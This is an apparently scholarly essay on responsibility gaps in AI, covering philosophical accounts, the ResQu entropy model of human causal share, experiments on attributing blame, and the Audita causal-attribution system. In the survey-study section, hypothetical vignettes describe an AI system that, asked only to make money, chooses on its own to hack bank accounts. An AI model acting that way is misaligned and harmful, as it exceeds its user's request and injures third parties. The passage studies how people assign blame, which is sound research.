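- An active responsibility gap opens when people do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. The manager of an IT company may sincerely believe that its products benefit the public and that their effect on privacy is somebody else's concern.

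One of these gaps can exist without the others. If the night analyst was negligent, there is no culpability gap, but the company may still be unable to tell the clinic why the tool flagged a backup job as an attack. Software that explained its recommendations would help the company answer the clinic, but it would not help a manager realize that tired analysts were the manager's concern.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the word "solutionism" for the belief that new technical or legal tools are enough to solve such problems. Their technical example is explainable AI, software that lets people study how it turns inputs into outputs. If an explanation reaches only a few specialists long after the event, it would not have helped anyone prevent the crash. It also reveals nothing about the organisations around the software. They also argue that explanations are not always necessary, since a commander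 who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be to blame for the civilians it kills. This is also a reply to Matthias, because people who cannot predict what a machine will do may know that they cannot.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's legal examples are schemes that compensate victims without proof of fault and proposals to make AI systems legal persons. Such schemes settle who pays, but they don't address risky conduct that happens to harm nobody, and a rich company may pay and carry on. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would prefer to design whole organisations for meaningful human control. Their criticism is fair when applied to anyone who promises to close all four gaps with one tool, but less fair when applied to an engineer with modest aims, because an explanation may be exactly what the doctor's patient lacks.

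### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers accept that nobody may be to blame but deny that this matters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Society accepts that a bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller would accept blameless accidents with AI too, if the technology reduced the total risk, minimised the risk to each person involved, and failed as rarely as was technically feasible.

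Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that courts know what care to expect of a bridge builder, but people are still arguing about what reasonable care means for AI. They also object to letting engineers set the standard, since engineers may honestly believe that they did all they could. They note that courts have been moving away from relying on doctors alone to say what is reasonable in medical negligence cases. Engineers can establish the lowest failure rate that anyone can achieve today, but that rate may still be too high to justify releasing the product, and a company can decide not to release it.

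Others look for someone to blame for an earlier choice. Drunk drivers who lose control of their cars are still to blame for the crash because they chose to drink. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) describes how one might trace an AI system's errors to whoever chose to use it. Logs are good for this kind of tracing. But installing a security tool usually isn't wrong in the way that drinking before driving is.

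Goetze reports a dispute between philosophers that bears on this difference. Michael Zimmerman holds that people are to blame for what they did in ignorance only if the ignorance came from an earlier act they knew was wrong. George Sher thinks they can also be to blame if the ignorance came from their own beliefs, desires and dispositions. If Zimmerman is right, an investigator who traces the outage back will often arrive at someone who is not to blame for it.

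Peter Königs suggests that someone is responsible, but that it is difficult to find out how responsible each person is. If so, better records would help a great deal. Oimann and Tollon find the suggestion promising but deny that making the software transparent and identifying every cause would solve the whole problem. An investigator could know every cause of the outage and still conclude that none of the people involved deserved blame.

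### Many hands

Long before learning machines existed, large organisations caused harms to which so many people contributed that no individual seemed responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI makes the problem worse in government. Agencies exchange and reuse one another's data, so a citizen who suffers from several small errors may not know where to complain.

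Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, goes further and argues that the AI responsibility gap is always one of two older problems. If we insist on finding responsible individuals, we face the problem of many hands. If we don't, we have to accept that a collective, such as a company, can itself be responsible. Which problem we face depends on how we understand AI agency.

The server case supports this view, because the analyst, the manager and the engineer could have blamed one another in the same way if the system had been a simple alarm that learned nothing. A case with only one person counts against it. Suppose a hobbyist builds a learning robot alone at home and takes every precaution anyone could think of. The robot discovers an unexpected way to open the garden gate and injures a passer-by. There is no group here, but Matthias's argument, if it works at all, applies to the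 hobbyist. Llorca Albareda's supporters could call the injury an ordinary accident, but then they need a reason to think Matthias's other cases are not accidents too.

Records can show how many people contributed to a harm, but not that a company can be guilty at all. This may not matter much to the clinic, because the company can explain the outage, pay for it and hire a second analyst whether or not it is guilty. It matters more to the employees, who may have to share the blame among themselves if the company cannot be guilty.

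### Answering without being at fault

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, gives a more general version of Baum, Kiener and colleagues' view of people who set an agent's rules. In this version, which Kiener calls "strict moral answerability", people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they fulfilled that duty perfectly.

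The main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. All drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people, so Kiener holds that this driver owes the child's parents an answer. The answer may be as short as saying that he did his best and failed, and it may include an apology. Unlike a defendant under strict liability, he can still clear himself by showing that he took due care.

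Kiener starts from a remark by the legal philosopher John Gardner that reasons do not disappear when people fail to act on them. Parents who could not take their children to the beach today have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver's reason to protect the child does not end with the accident. He can no longer protect the child, but he still has reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. If he dismissed the death as bad luck, he would show them disrespect and so harm them again. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. David Shoemaker disagrees, holding that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which the accident does not.

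With AI, Kiener's test makes many people answerable at once. For example, Carol designs the software for a self-driving car that Dan owns. The software speeds the car up when the sensors detect clear conditions, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear weather. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but Carol and Dan are both answerable because they contributed to it and had a duty to guard against crashes. Many of the testers, regulators and interface designers are answerable for the same reason.

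Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This is also a problem, because nobody can call all the responsible people to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. One remedy is for a suitable person to come forward and take responsibility, so that others can demand answers from that person without injustice.

Technical investigation can help a lot here by establishing who caused what. In another version of the case, Dan's settings make the car speed up, but a fault in Carol's backup system would have done so if they hadn't. Carol is then not answerable for the crash, because her system never acted. An investigator with good logs could tell which version had occurred.

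Logs are less useful for dividing responsibility, because an investigator has to choose a theory of causation before using a log to assign any share. Suppose Carol and Dan each made an error in two crashes. In the first, either error alone was enough to cause the crash. In the second, it took both. If causing something means transferring energy to it, Carol contributed more to the first crash. If it means making a difference to what happens, she contributed more to the second, which would not have happened without her error.

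Matthias says at the start of the paper that calling people responsible means either that they should be able to explain themselves when asked or that they are fitting targets of reactions such as resentment and praise. Kiener therefore doesn't change the subject by focusing on explanation rather than blame. If Kiener is right, somebody will nearly always owe the victims an explanation, though there may still be nobody for them to resent. Kiener doubts that anyone would also need blame once people reliably answered for what they had done, but some victims would surely disagree.

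Goetze reaches a similar conclusion from an example about parents. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, although they did nothing wrong. Goetze explains this by "moral entanglement", which arises where it is unclear how far a person's agency is involved in what someone or something else does. Parents shape their children, and the designers of an AI system choose its training data and decide when its training is complete. Goetze argues that when the system does harm, its designers should apologise, explain, try to make amends and correct the system, even if none of them is to blame. The duty is stronger where the connection matters more to who the person is, so parents usually owe more than citizens whose state has done wrong.

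Goetze prefers this account to strict liability and professional codes because it starts from duties that people already feel. But the comparison with parents fits a lone inventor better than a junior programmer, who may have had no say over where the company sold the system. If duties grow with how strongly people identify with their work, they will fall most heavily on the employees who care most about it. A technical method that showed exactly which design choices had led to a harm would remove some of the uncertainty that entangles people, but it would not show how close a connection has to be before someone owes an apology.

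### Giving up control for a benefit

In *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, Gong (2025) proposes that when nobody seems to be responsible, responsibility should go mainly to people who once had control, voluntarily used it in a way that led to its loss, and expected to benefit personally from doing so. Gong claims that every supposed gap involves at least one such person. In the server case, it might be a manager who bought the tool to save on night staff and expected a bonus for it.

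Records could confirm much of this, such as who signed the contract and who stood to gain. But the claim that there is always someone responsible is doubtful. A volunteer doctor might install a free cancer program, written by a charity, in a remote village and expect nothing in return. Counting the satisfaction of helping as a personal benefit would make the condition useless for identifying who is responsible, because almost everyone would then benefit from almost everything they choose to do. Microsoft's customers who never changed the default level of automation are another hard case, because it is unclear whether leaving a setting alone counts as voluntarily giving up control.

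The rule is based on the principle that, in fairness, those who hope to gain from a risk should bear the resulting losses. This is attractive as a rule about compensation but harder to defend as a rule about blame, because expecting a bonus does not make a careful decision careless.

### Splitting the concept

Some of these disputes may persist because people use the term "responsibility gap" for different problems. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, would replace it with "epistemic responsibility gap", for difficulty identifying who is to blame, and "control misalignment", for a wrong distribution of control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, had already called the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent. They urged people to look instead at mismatches between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it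 should have or imitate.

This division makes it easier to see what engineers can contribute. If nobody knows whether the manager had heard about the exhausted analysts, a stored email could close the epistemic gap. Finding a control misalignment also requires judgement, as did the rule about responsibility, authority and ability.

Neither of the new terms covers the case that worried Matthias, in which investigators know everything, the right people had control, and the machine still did serious harm. According to Mainz and colleagues, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp regard some supposed responsibility gaps as cases of harm for which nobody is to blame. That is a reasonable description, but it will not satisfy people who feel that someone ought to be responsible.

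### Gaps that might be welcome

John Danaher thinks a responsibility gap may sometimes be good. People face tragic choices, in which they must sacrifice one serious obligation to meet another, and these choices can trouble them long afterwards. Delegating such a choice to a machine could spare them some of that burden.

Mainz and colleagues discuss Danaher's argument and offer a broader one. They imagine a government that can let either officials or an AI system decide who receives financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, and each mistake would deprive somebody of money they are owed. If officials decide, some of them will also be responsible for wrongdoing, which is bad for them. They may suffer punishment or guilt, and Mainz and colleagues think the officials' lives go worse even if nobody ever finds out.

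To support this last claim, they ask you to imagine that your child Anna and another person, Dora, have injured each other in a fight that one of them wrongfully started. Even though nobody will ever learn who started it, you would still hope it was not Anna. An AI system spares the officials this kind of harm, which gives the government a reason to prefer it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

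One objection is that automation also deprives people of the good of being responsible for right decisions. Mainz and colleagues answer that a right decision does not simply cancel a wrong one. Suppose each right decision on a job application counts for +10 and each wrong one for −10. Two right decisions total 20, and so do three right decisions and a wrong one. But if the wrong decision was a racist rejection, most people would rather have made only the two right ones.

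The thought about Anna is convincing, but it concerns someone who starts a fight. Many of the officials' mistakes would be honest, and they would deserve little blame for them anyway. The argument also covers only how the gap benefits the wrongdoer. An applicant wrongly refused a month's rent would lose the chance to demand an apology from the official who made the decision. A test could confirm that the officials and the system were equally accurate, but it could not settle whether an official's clear conscience matters more than the applicant's claim to an apology.

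### Being responsible and being held responsible

Oimann and Tollon think the debate has made little progress because its participants start from different theories of responsibility and seldom say so. On the more traditional theory, whether people are responsible depends on capacities such as control and knowledge, and others should hold them responsible only if they have those capacities. Many philosophers trace the alternative to Peter Strawson's 1962 paper *Freedom and Resentment*. It treats the practice of holding people responsible as basic, and being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes.

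Sparrow, Roff and Himmelreich all start from capacities, and Himmelreich disagrees with the other two only about whether a commander has the kind of control that matters. Daniel Tigard starts instead from practice. People hold one another responsible in many ways, by asking for explanations as well as blaming, and they adapt them to new circumstances, so Tigard sees no single gap for AI to open. Oimann and Tollon found no author who starts from practice and also believes in the gap. Proof that nobody could have predicted the outage would therefore matter much more to Sparrow than to Tigard, who could reply that the clinic and the company can still work out who should explain the outage.

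Tigard's kind of theory seems to give measurement a larger role, because surveys can record how people react. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are willing to blame machines, as participants in the bail experiment were, but Oimann and Tollon observe that few philosophers want to do the same. The usual answer is that a reaction counts only if it is fitting. Small children, for example, would not become responsible just because most people began to blame them. Someone must therefore judge which reactions count, as on Hume's theory.

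Philosophers who start from capacities need a similar judgement. Suppose engineers searched the vendor's files and found no sign that anyone had known about the tool's trouble with backup jobs. The vendor might still be to blame for not running the trial that would have revealed it. Engineers cannot learn from records of the tool's behaviour how many trials a vendor ought to run before selling it.

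## Measuring the human's share of a decision: the ResQu model

With good records, engineers can tackle the narrower problem of how much a person contributed to decisions they made with a machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, calculate this contribution as a number between 0 and 1. They imagine an observer who knows everything the automation did and tries to predict the outcome. The person's contribution is 0 if the observer can always predict the outcome, and 1 if knowing the automation's part doesn't help at all.

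Douer and Meyer intend the number to measure only causal responsibility, which they distinguish from role responsibility. They worry about jobs in which someone has a duty to answer for a process but hardly affects it, and they hope designers and regulators will use the number to spot such jobs before anyone has to do them.

### Entropy and the formula

The model relies on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a variable X can take several values x, each with probability p(x), its entropy is

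H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0 because the outcome is certain. Conditional entropy, written H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y.

Douer and Meyer divide the automation's work into the measurements it takes (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis of them (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). If Z is the action that finally happens, the human share is

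Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The formula is simpler when the machine only makes a recommendation, Y, and a person chooses the action, X. The human's share is then H(X | Y) / H(X).

Suppose that the security tool recommends disconnecting a computer in half of all incidents and leaving it connected in the other half. Whichever it recommends, the analyst follows the advice 90% of the time. Overall, the two actions are equally likely, so the uncertainty about what the analyst will do is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, we are unsure only whether the analyst followed it:

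−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

The analyst's share of causal responsibility is therefore 0.47, even though the analyst overrules only one recommendation in ten. The share measures how unsure an observer remains about what the analyst will do, not the proportion of decisions the analyst changes, and even occasional overruling makes the analyst much harder to predict. If the analyst followed the advice 99% of the time, the share would be 0.08.

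The formula doesn't account for why the analyst departs from the advice. An analyst who overrides one recommendation in ten on good evidence has the same share as one who clicks the wrong button one time in ten. An analyst who ignores the tool and tosses a coin has a share of 1. One who always does the opposite of what the tool recommends has a share of 0, because the recommendation perfectly predicts the action. Douer and Meyer avoid such results in their theoretical calculations by assuming a rational person who makes the best use of all available information, but anyone who applies the formula to real clicks has to watch for them.

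### Why the power to overrule may not help

Douer and Meyer illustrate the model with a weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or a non-target. An operator can always overrule it. The operator and the machine use different clues, such as an object's appearance and its electromagnetic signature, and neither set of clues is decisive. d′ ("d prime") measures how well an observer can tell targets from non-targets. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average readings for the two, so an observer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell them apart.

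If the operator and the designers agree about how bad each kind of error is, the operator's share falls as the machine's d′ rises. Douer and Meyer prove that this share approaches 0 as the machine becomes better and better relative to the operator. In their numerical example, the share drops below 20% once the machine's d′ is more than twice the operator's, and is close to 0 once the machine's d′ is more than three times the operator's.

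This happens without anyone restricting the operator. A sensible driver in an unfamiliar city can turn wherever they like but will usually follow the satnav, so anyone who knows the satnav's route can predict the driver's. Similarly, a rational operator can overrule a classifier that is much better than they are, but rarely will, because they rarely have a good reason to disagree with it.

The model also gives the same share to an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only cancel it, provided both have time to act, because they receive the same information. The share therefore doesn't reflect that if the operator falls asleep, no attack happens under the first arrangement, but attacks go ahead under the second.

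Another difficulty is that entropy doesn't measure how much is at stake. Suppose an officer accepts 999 recommendations in 1,000 and refuses the one that would have destroyed an airliner. Under the assumptions of the analyst example, the officer's share is only about 0.01, but most people would still think it important that the officer was there.

The theoretical share also depends on how the machine's designers and its operator weigh different errors. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, the machine's d′ is three times the operator's, and the operator's share is below 10% when the designers and the operator weigh errors alike. The share rises to between 40% and 50% when the machine's and operator's thresholds for calling something a target differ by more than a factor of ten. If the designers consider missed targets much worse than the operator does, the machine will call more things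 targets than the operator would want, and the operator will do better to rely more on their own judgement. To calculate a night analyst's ideal share, an engineer would therefore need the ratio of the harm of a missed attack to that of a needless outage, which testing cannot measure. The measured share doesn't require this ratio, because it is calculated from the frequencies of recommendations and clicks.

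### Testing the model on students

Real people are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with human behaviour. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. In each trial they saw a rectangle representing a product. Defective products tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed how an automatic system had classified the product, and the student accepted or rejected it. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact product, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

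Every student worked with two systems, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87%. For half of the students, the rectangles overlapped so much that even an ideal inspector working alone would only have matched the weaker system. For the others, they overlapped less, and an ideal inspector would have matched the stronger one. Students did 100 trials with each system, the first 50 for practice.

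In a second experiment, 30 more students worked with the harder rectangles and two strong systems. One system weighed errors the same way as the students' scoring. The other was extremely cautious, catching 99.6% of the defective products but also flagging 65% of the intact ones.

| Student's own ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
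| Low | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | Stronger, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Stronger, very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the average measured share closely followed the prediction (r = 0.98), and students' average ratings of their own contribution followed the measured share (r = 0.94). Each correlation comes from only six pairs of averages, however, and the prediction was far off in the case most relevant to advanced AI, where a weak person works with a strong system. The model predicted a human share of 12% in that case, but the students' share was 46% in the first experiment and 43% in the second.

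Those students overestimated their own ability. With the strong system's help they achieved a d′ of about 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the colour of the square. Their larger share made the decisions worse, and a regulator who set a minimum human share could cause the same problem.

Douer and Meyer measured what they call subjective responsibility by asking students how far they had used the system and whether they could have done as well without it. They did not ask whether the students deserved blame for their mistakes. The best predictor of the students' ratings was how good they thought the system was, ahead of how much they had actually contributed.

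Students also rated whether another person helped by this system "remains responsible for the classification process". Weak students with the strong system gave an average of 4.3 out of 7, although they had rated their own contribution at 2.5. Douer and Meyer put the two sets of answers on a common scale and conclude that students judged others much as they judged themselves. But the questions differ in meaning, and the students may have thought that someone can remain responsible for a process while contributing little to it.

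### The dairy operator

Managers at an Israeli cheese factory seem to have thought so. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies a fault that occurred there about once a month. A sensor signals to the control room when one of 30 milk containers is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush the container with detergent. Sometimes the sensor short-circuits and signals that a full container is empty. If the operator then presses the button, the milk is lost.

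When an alert arrives, there is a 99.975% chance that the container is empty. Operators thought they could tell correctly without the sensor 90% of the time. An operator who doubts an alert can climb a ladder and look, which takes 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels in lost production. Pressing the button without looking costs much less on average, even when the operator suspects a false alert. The chance that the container holds milk is then only about 0.2%, and ruining the milk costs about 5,040 shekels, so the average loss is about 11 shekels. The best policy is therefore always to obey the alert, and an operator who does so has a share of 0 because they add nothing to the sensor's decision.

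The researchers then described an accident to five people at the plant. An operator had obeyed a false alert on a busy morning, and the factory had lost 2,000 litres of milk. The shift manager, who was out of the room, had filled the milk container half an hour earlier. A control-room operator thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor considered the operator fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker gave similar ratings.

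Douer and colleagues compare these judgements to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their situation. The study had only one person in each job, so it can only illustrate the disagreement. It also doesn't show that the managers were mistaken. They complained that the operator should have called the shift manager, but the calculation includes only two options, pressing the button or climbing the ladder. By the study's figures, a call would have been worthwhile only if the operator already doubted the alert and the call cost less than about 11 shekels, or 13 seconds of lost production. The complaint is therefore weak, but whoever sets up such a calculation has to decide which options a responsible operator should consider.

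The production worker's reason was that control-room operators are responsible for such mistakes in general, which sounds like a claim about the operator's role. The researchers had asked how responsible the operator was for the losses without saying what kind of responsibility they meant, so the worker could have accepted, without contradiction, that the operator's causal share was 0.

### Judging a single decision

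A share is an average over many decisions, whereas inquiries usually concern one. In 2011 the bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals, after it had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether such a resignation is justified. They point out that the original formula cannot help, because a single event has no distribution from which to calculate entropy. (Formulas that count how much would have had to change for a person's act to matter do apply to single events.)

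They propose two new scores, one for how much of the information behind a decision came from the person and one for how reasonable the decision was. In their example, one case in five is a real signal, such as an attack on a network. The system reports a signal, and its report alone would make a real one 72% likely. The operator's own observation alone would make it only 1% likely. Together, the two make it 8% likely. This is much closer to the operator's estimate than to the system's, so the operator gets 79% of the credit for the information. The operator dismisses the report, and the signal turns out to be real.

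To score the decision, Douer and Meyer assign 10 points to each correct decision, −10 to a false alarm and −20 to a missed signal. The expected value of dismissing the report is then

0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

and the expected value of acting on it is −8.4. The reasonableness of a choice is e raised to the power of its expected value minus that of the best choice. The operator made the best choice and so scores 1, the maximum. On this account the operator was unlucky, not careless, which is a sensible verdict and one that people who know the outcome may find hard to reach.

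But the score depends on how many points each outcome is given. If a missed signal counted as −300 and everything else stayed the same, dismissing the report would have an expected value of −14.8, and the operator's score would fall from 1 (perfectly reasonable) to about 0.002, even though they had seen and done nothing different. Douer and Meyer use the values the person attaches to the outcomes. An inquiry would more likely need the values the person ought to have had, because otherwise an analyst who cared nothing about a clinic's delivery could score 1 for ignoring it.

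The score also depends on the units. In another of their examples, the two choices are almost equally good, and the slightly worse one scores 0.78. If the same gains and losses were recorded in units a tenth of the size, every value would be ten times larger and the score would fall to about 0.09. A board that wanted to discipline everyone who scored below 0.5 would therefore first have to justify its units. The best choice scores 1 in any units, so the method can identify it reliably once the values are fixed.

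### What follows from a low share

Suppose the night analyst's measured share is 0.05. The analyst's lawyer might argue that someone who contributed so little should not take the blame. The clinic might reply that this makes the company's conduct worse, since it gave the job to a person who could contribute almost nothing. The vendor might say that analysts rightly follow such a good tool and that the outage was nobody's fault. The manager might say that the company hired the analyst to check the tool's advice and that a share of 0.05 shows the analyst didn't. All four can accept the number and still disagree about what the analyst and the company owed to others.

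Further measurement can weaken some of these arguments. If a rational analyst with the same information would have had a share of 0.05, the manager's complaint fails, because the analyst was right to follow the tool so often. If that share would have been 0.4, the vendor's defence is hard to sustain. Engineers could also calculate the share separately for the first and last hours of each shift. Douer and Meyer warn that the formula assumes stable behaviour, which tiredness upsets, but in later work they suggest restricting the calculation to stable periods. If every analyst's share fell from 0.4 to 0.05 by the tenth hour, the rota would be a much more likely explanation than one person's laziness. The company would still need the premise that whoever sets a rota should answer for its effects, but few people would then dispute it.

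The formula also doesn't show who is responsible for the remaining 95%. Douer and Meyer's model has only two parts, a human and an automated module. The vendor's choice of threshold affects the module's behaviour, and the manager's choice of rota affects the analyst's, but neither the vendor nor the manager has a share in the model. The clinic cannot sue the module, so it would have to identify a responsible person or company by other means.

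Douer and Meyer argue that simply demanding a human in the loop may be "misleading and futile", which challenges laws that require human oversight. They expect that as machines improve, people will have to either remove the operator or limit the automation, because otherwise operators may be there only to satisfy a rule. The calculations support their warning that a person's presence doesn't guarantee influence. But influence may not be the only good reason to have a person there. For example, a defendant might want a judge to hear the case even if the judge nearly always agreed with the software.

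### Whom onlookers blame

Psychologists have also studied how people assign responsibility without a formula. The 2021 study of bail decisions, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, surveyed two groups of about 200 Americans. Each participant read eight short cases based on real defendants in Florida. In one survey, a human or an AI program advised the judge; in the other, a human or an AI program made the decision. Participants rated from −3 to 3 how much they agreed with statements about eight kinds of responsibility.

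Human advisors scored 0.75 points higher than AI advisors on authority but only 0.11 higher on blame. Human decision-makers scored 0.89 points higher than AI ones on authority and 0.03 higher on blame. Neither difference in blame was statistically significant. Participants agreed most strongly that advisors and decision-makers should justify their actions, and expected nearly as much justification from AI as from people. They assigned little blame or liability to either.

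In the study's survey about advice, the judge always followed the advisor, but participants rated only the advisor. The results therefore do not show how people would divide blame between a judge and the software, which is the kind of division at issue in the server case.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to rate both a person and an AI system. In their basic story, a user called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Fifty people rated how far each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame, from 0 to 100. The AI averaged 80 for causation and 78 for blame, while Brown averaged 42 and 45.

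Two further studies, each with about 160 people, varied who had chosen the crime and who had carried it out.

| Story | Causation: human / AI | Blame: human / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack the bank | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 |
| Human asks for money; AI chooses hacking | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 |
| AI sets its own goal and chooses hacking | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 |
| AI tells human to hack the bank | 84 / 56 | 87 / 57 |
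| AI asks for money; human chooses hacking | 93 / 27 | 94 / 26 |

When only one of the two had chosen the crime, participants blamed that one more, whether human or AI. When one ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or followed it. They also blamed a human who chose hacking more than an AI that made the same choice, rating them 94 and 74. Participants rated each party separately, so the ratings need not add up to 100 and are not shares of blame. The ratings also reflect intent, which the ResQu model leaves out. Under the model, two operators with the same pattern of clicks have the same share, even if one of them intends to steal.

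In a fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could suggest ways of attacking banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. A user then ordered the hacking. Participants rated the developer 78 for both causation and blame, compared with 54 and 49 for the AI and 86 and 88 for the user. In another version, the developer had neglected its safety tests and the user had asked only for money. Participants saw the user as significantly less of a cause than in the earlier study without a developer, even though this time the user had also gone shopping and left the AI running unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed.

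The most troubling result came from the fifth study, in which Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's average causation rating was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single system, even though the request was the same. The blame rating was 28 instead of 50. Some of the difference might come from the participants, since the researchers recruited the two groups separately and the second was about eight years older on average. But if the effect is real, a company could reduce the blame on its staff by describing its software in more detail in the incident report.

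### From what people judge to what is right

Carro and Lagnado call their approach descriptive and do not claim to show who ought to be responsible. But they say their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants considered humans causally responsible even when the AI had acted autonomously. This doesn't answer Matthias, who claims that blaming humans would be unjust, which could be true even if everyone blamed them. Participants also knew from the stories that the developer had ignored or neglected tests, whereas Matthias's hardest cases involve developers who did everything they could.

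A further argument, such as one from the law, would give the findings more weight. Carro and Lagnado note that courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so studies like theirs may help to predict what a jury will do. If judges ought to follow common sense, perhaps because people can obey only laws they understand, the findings would also be relevant to what a court should decide. Someone who thinks judges should correct popular prejudice would draw the opposite conclusion.

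Psychologists can also give people reasons to distrust their own judgements. Most people would probably agree, on reflection, that describing a machine as two components should not halve a user's responsibility. Others might say that the longer description makes it clearer how little the user had to do with the crime. An experiment can show that the description changed the ratings, but someone has to judge which description is fairer.

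## Calculating blame from signed records: the Audita system

The ResQu model measures one person's influence, but after an accident there are often several suspects. For such cases, Du and Chen (2026) propose *Audita*, a system that keeps a signed record of the messages that AI agents, robots and human supervisors send one another. After an accident, it calculates how much each of them helped cause it and checks whether each broke a rule. Du and Chen mainly have factories in mind, where an AI planner may command a fleet of robots. If a robot injures a worker, its maker, the supplier of the planner, the factory's operator and the insurer all have reasons to blame one another.

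### Actual causes

Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, under which an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test misses the cause when something else would have done the same harm. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives the example of two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down shortly before fire B arrives. Fire B would have burned it down anyway, so fire A fails the test even though it destroyed the house.

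Halpern and Pearl try to identify actual causes, the causes of one particular event. They describe a situation with equations for how each variable depends on others, then ask whether the harm would have depended on the suspected cause if certain other things had been different. For example, fire A is an actual cause of the house burning down because, if firefighters had reached the house after fire A arrived but before fire B did, the house would have survived without fire A.

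The hard part is deciding which hypothetical changes to allow. If investigators may suppose that fire A never happened, they can show that the house's destruction depended on fire B. Audita uses a stricter rule from Halpern (2015), *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, under which investigators may hold other facts fixed as they actually were but may not invent different ones.

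Halpern illustrates the rule with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have broken anyway. Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle survives if we remove her throw and hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it. Billy's throw is not a cause because the bottle still breaks without it, whatever other facts we hold fixed.

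This only works if the model has a variable for whether Billy's rock hit the bottle. A model with just the two throws and the bottle cannot distinguish the children. Halpern and Pearl accept that one thing causes another only relative to a model, and they think people should argue about which model is better. In the server case, an investigator whose model contains only the tool's recommendation and the analyst's click cannot identify the manager's rota as a cause. Even two accurate models can include different people, so somebody has to choose between them.

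### The degree of responsibility

An event can have many causes, and Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to grade them. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the cause became decisive. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

Suppose eleven people vote and a candidate wins 6 to 5. Any one of the six majority voters could have reversed the result by switching sides, with no other changes, so k is 0 and each of them has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, a single switch only makes the result 10 to 1. Five other voters would have to switch before one voter became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

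These degrees need not add up to 1. They total 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the unanimous one. They also don't reflect how much each person contributed. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Removing either heap would have prevented the collapse, so the two people have the same degree of responsibility, although many would hold the first more responsible.

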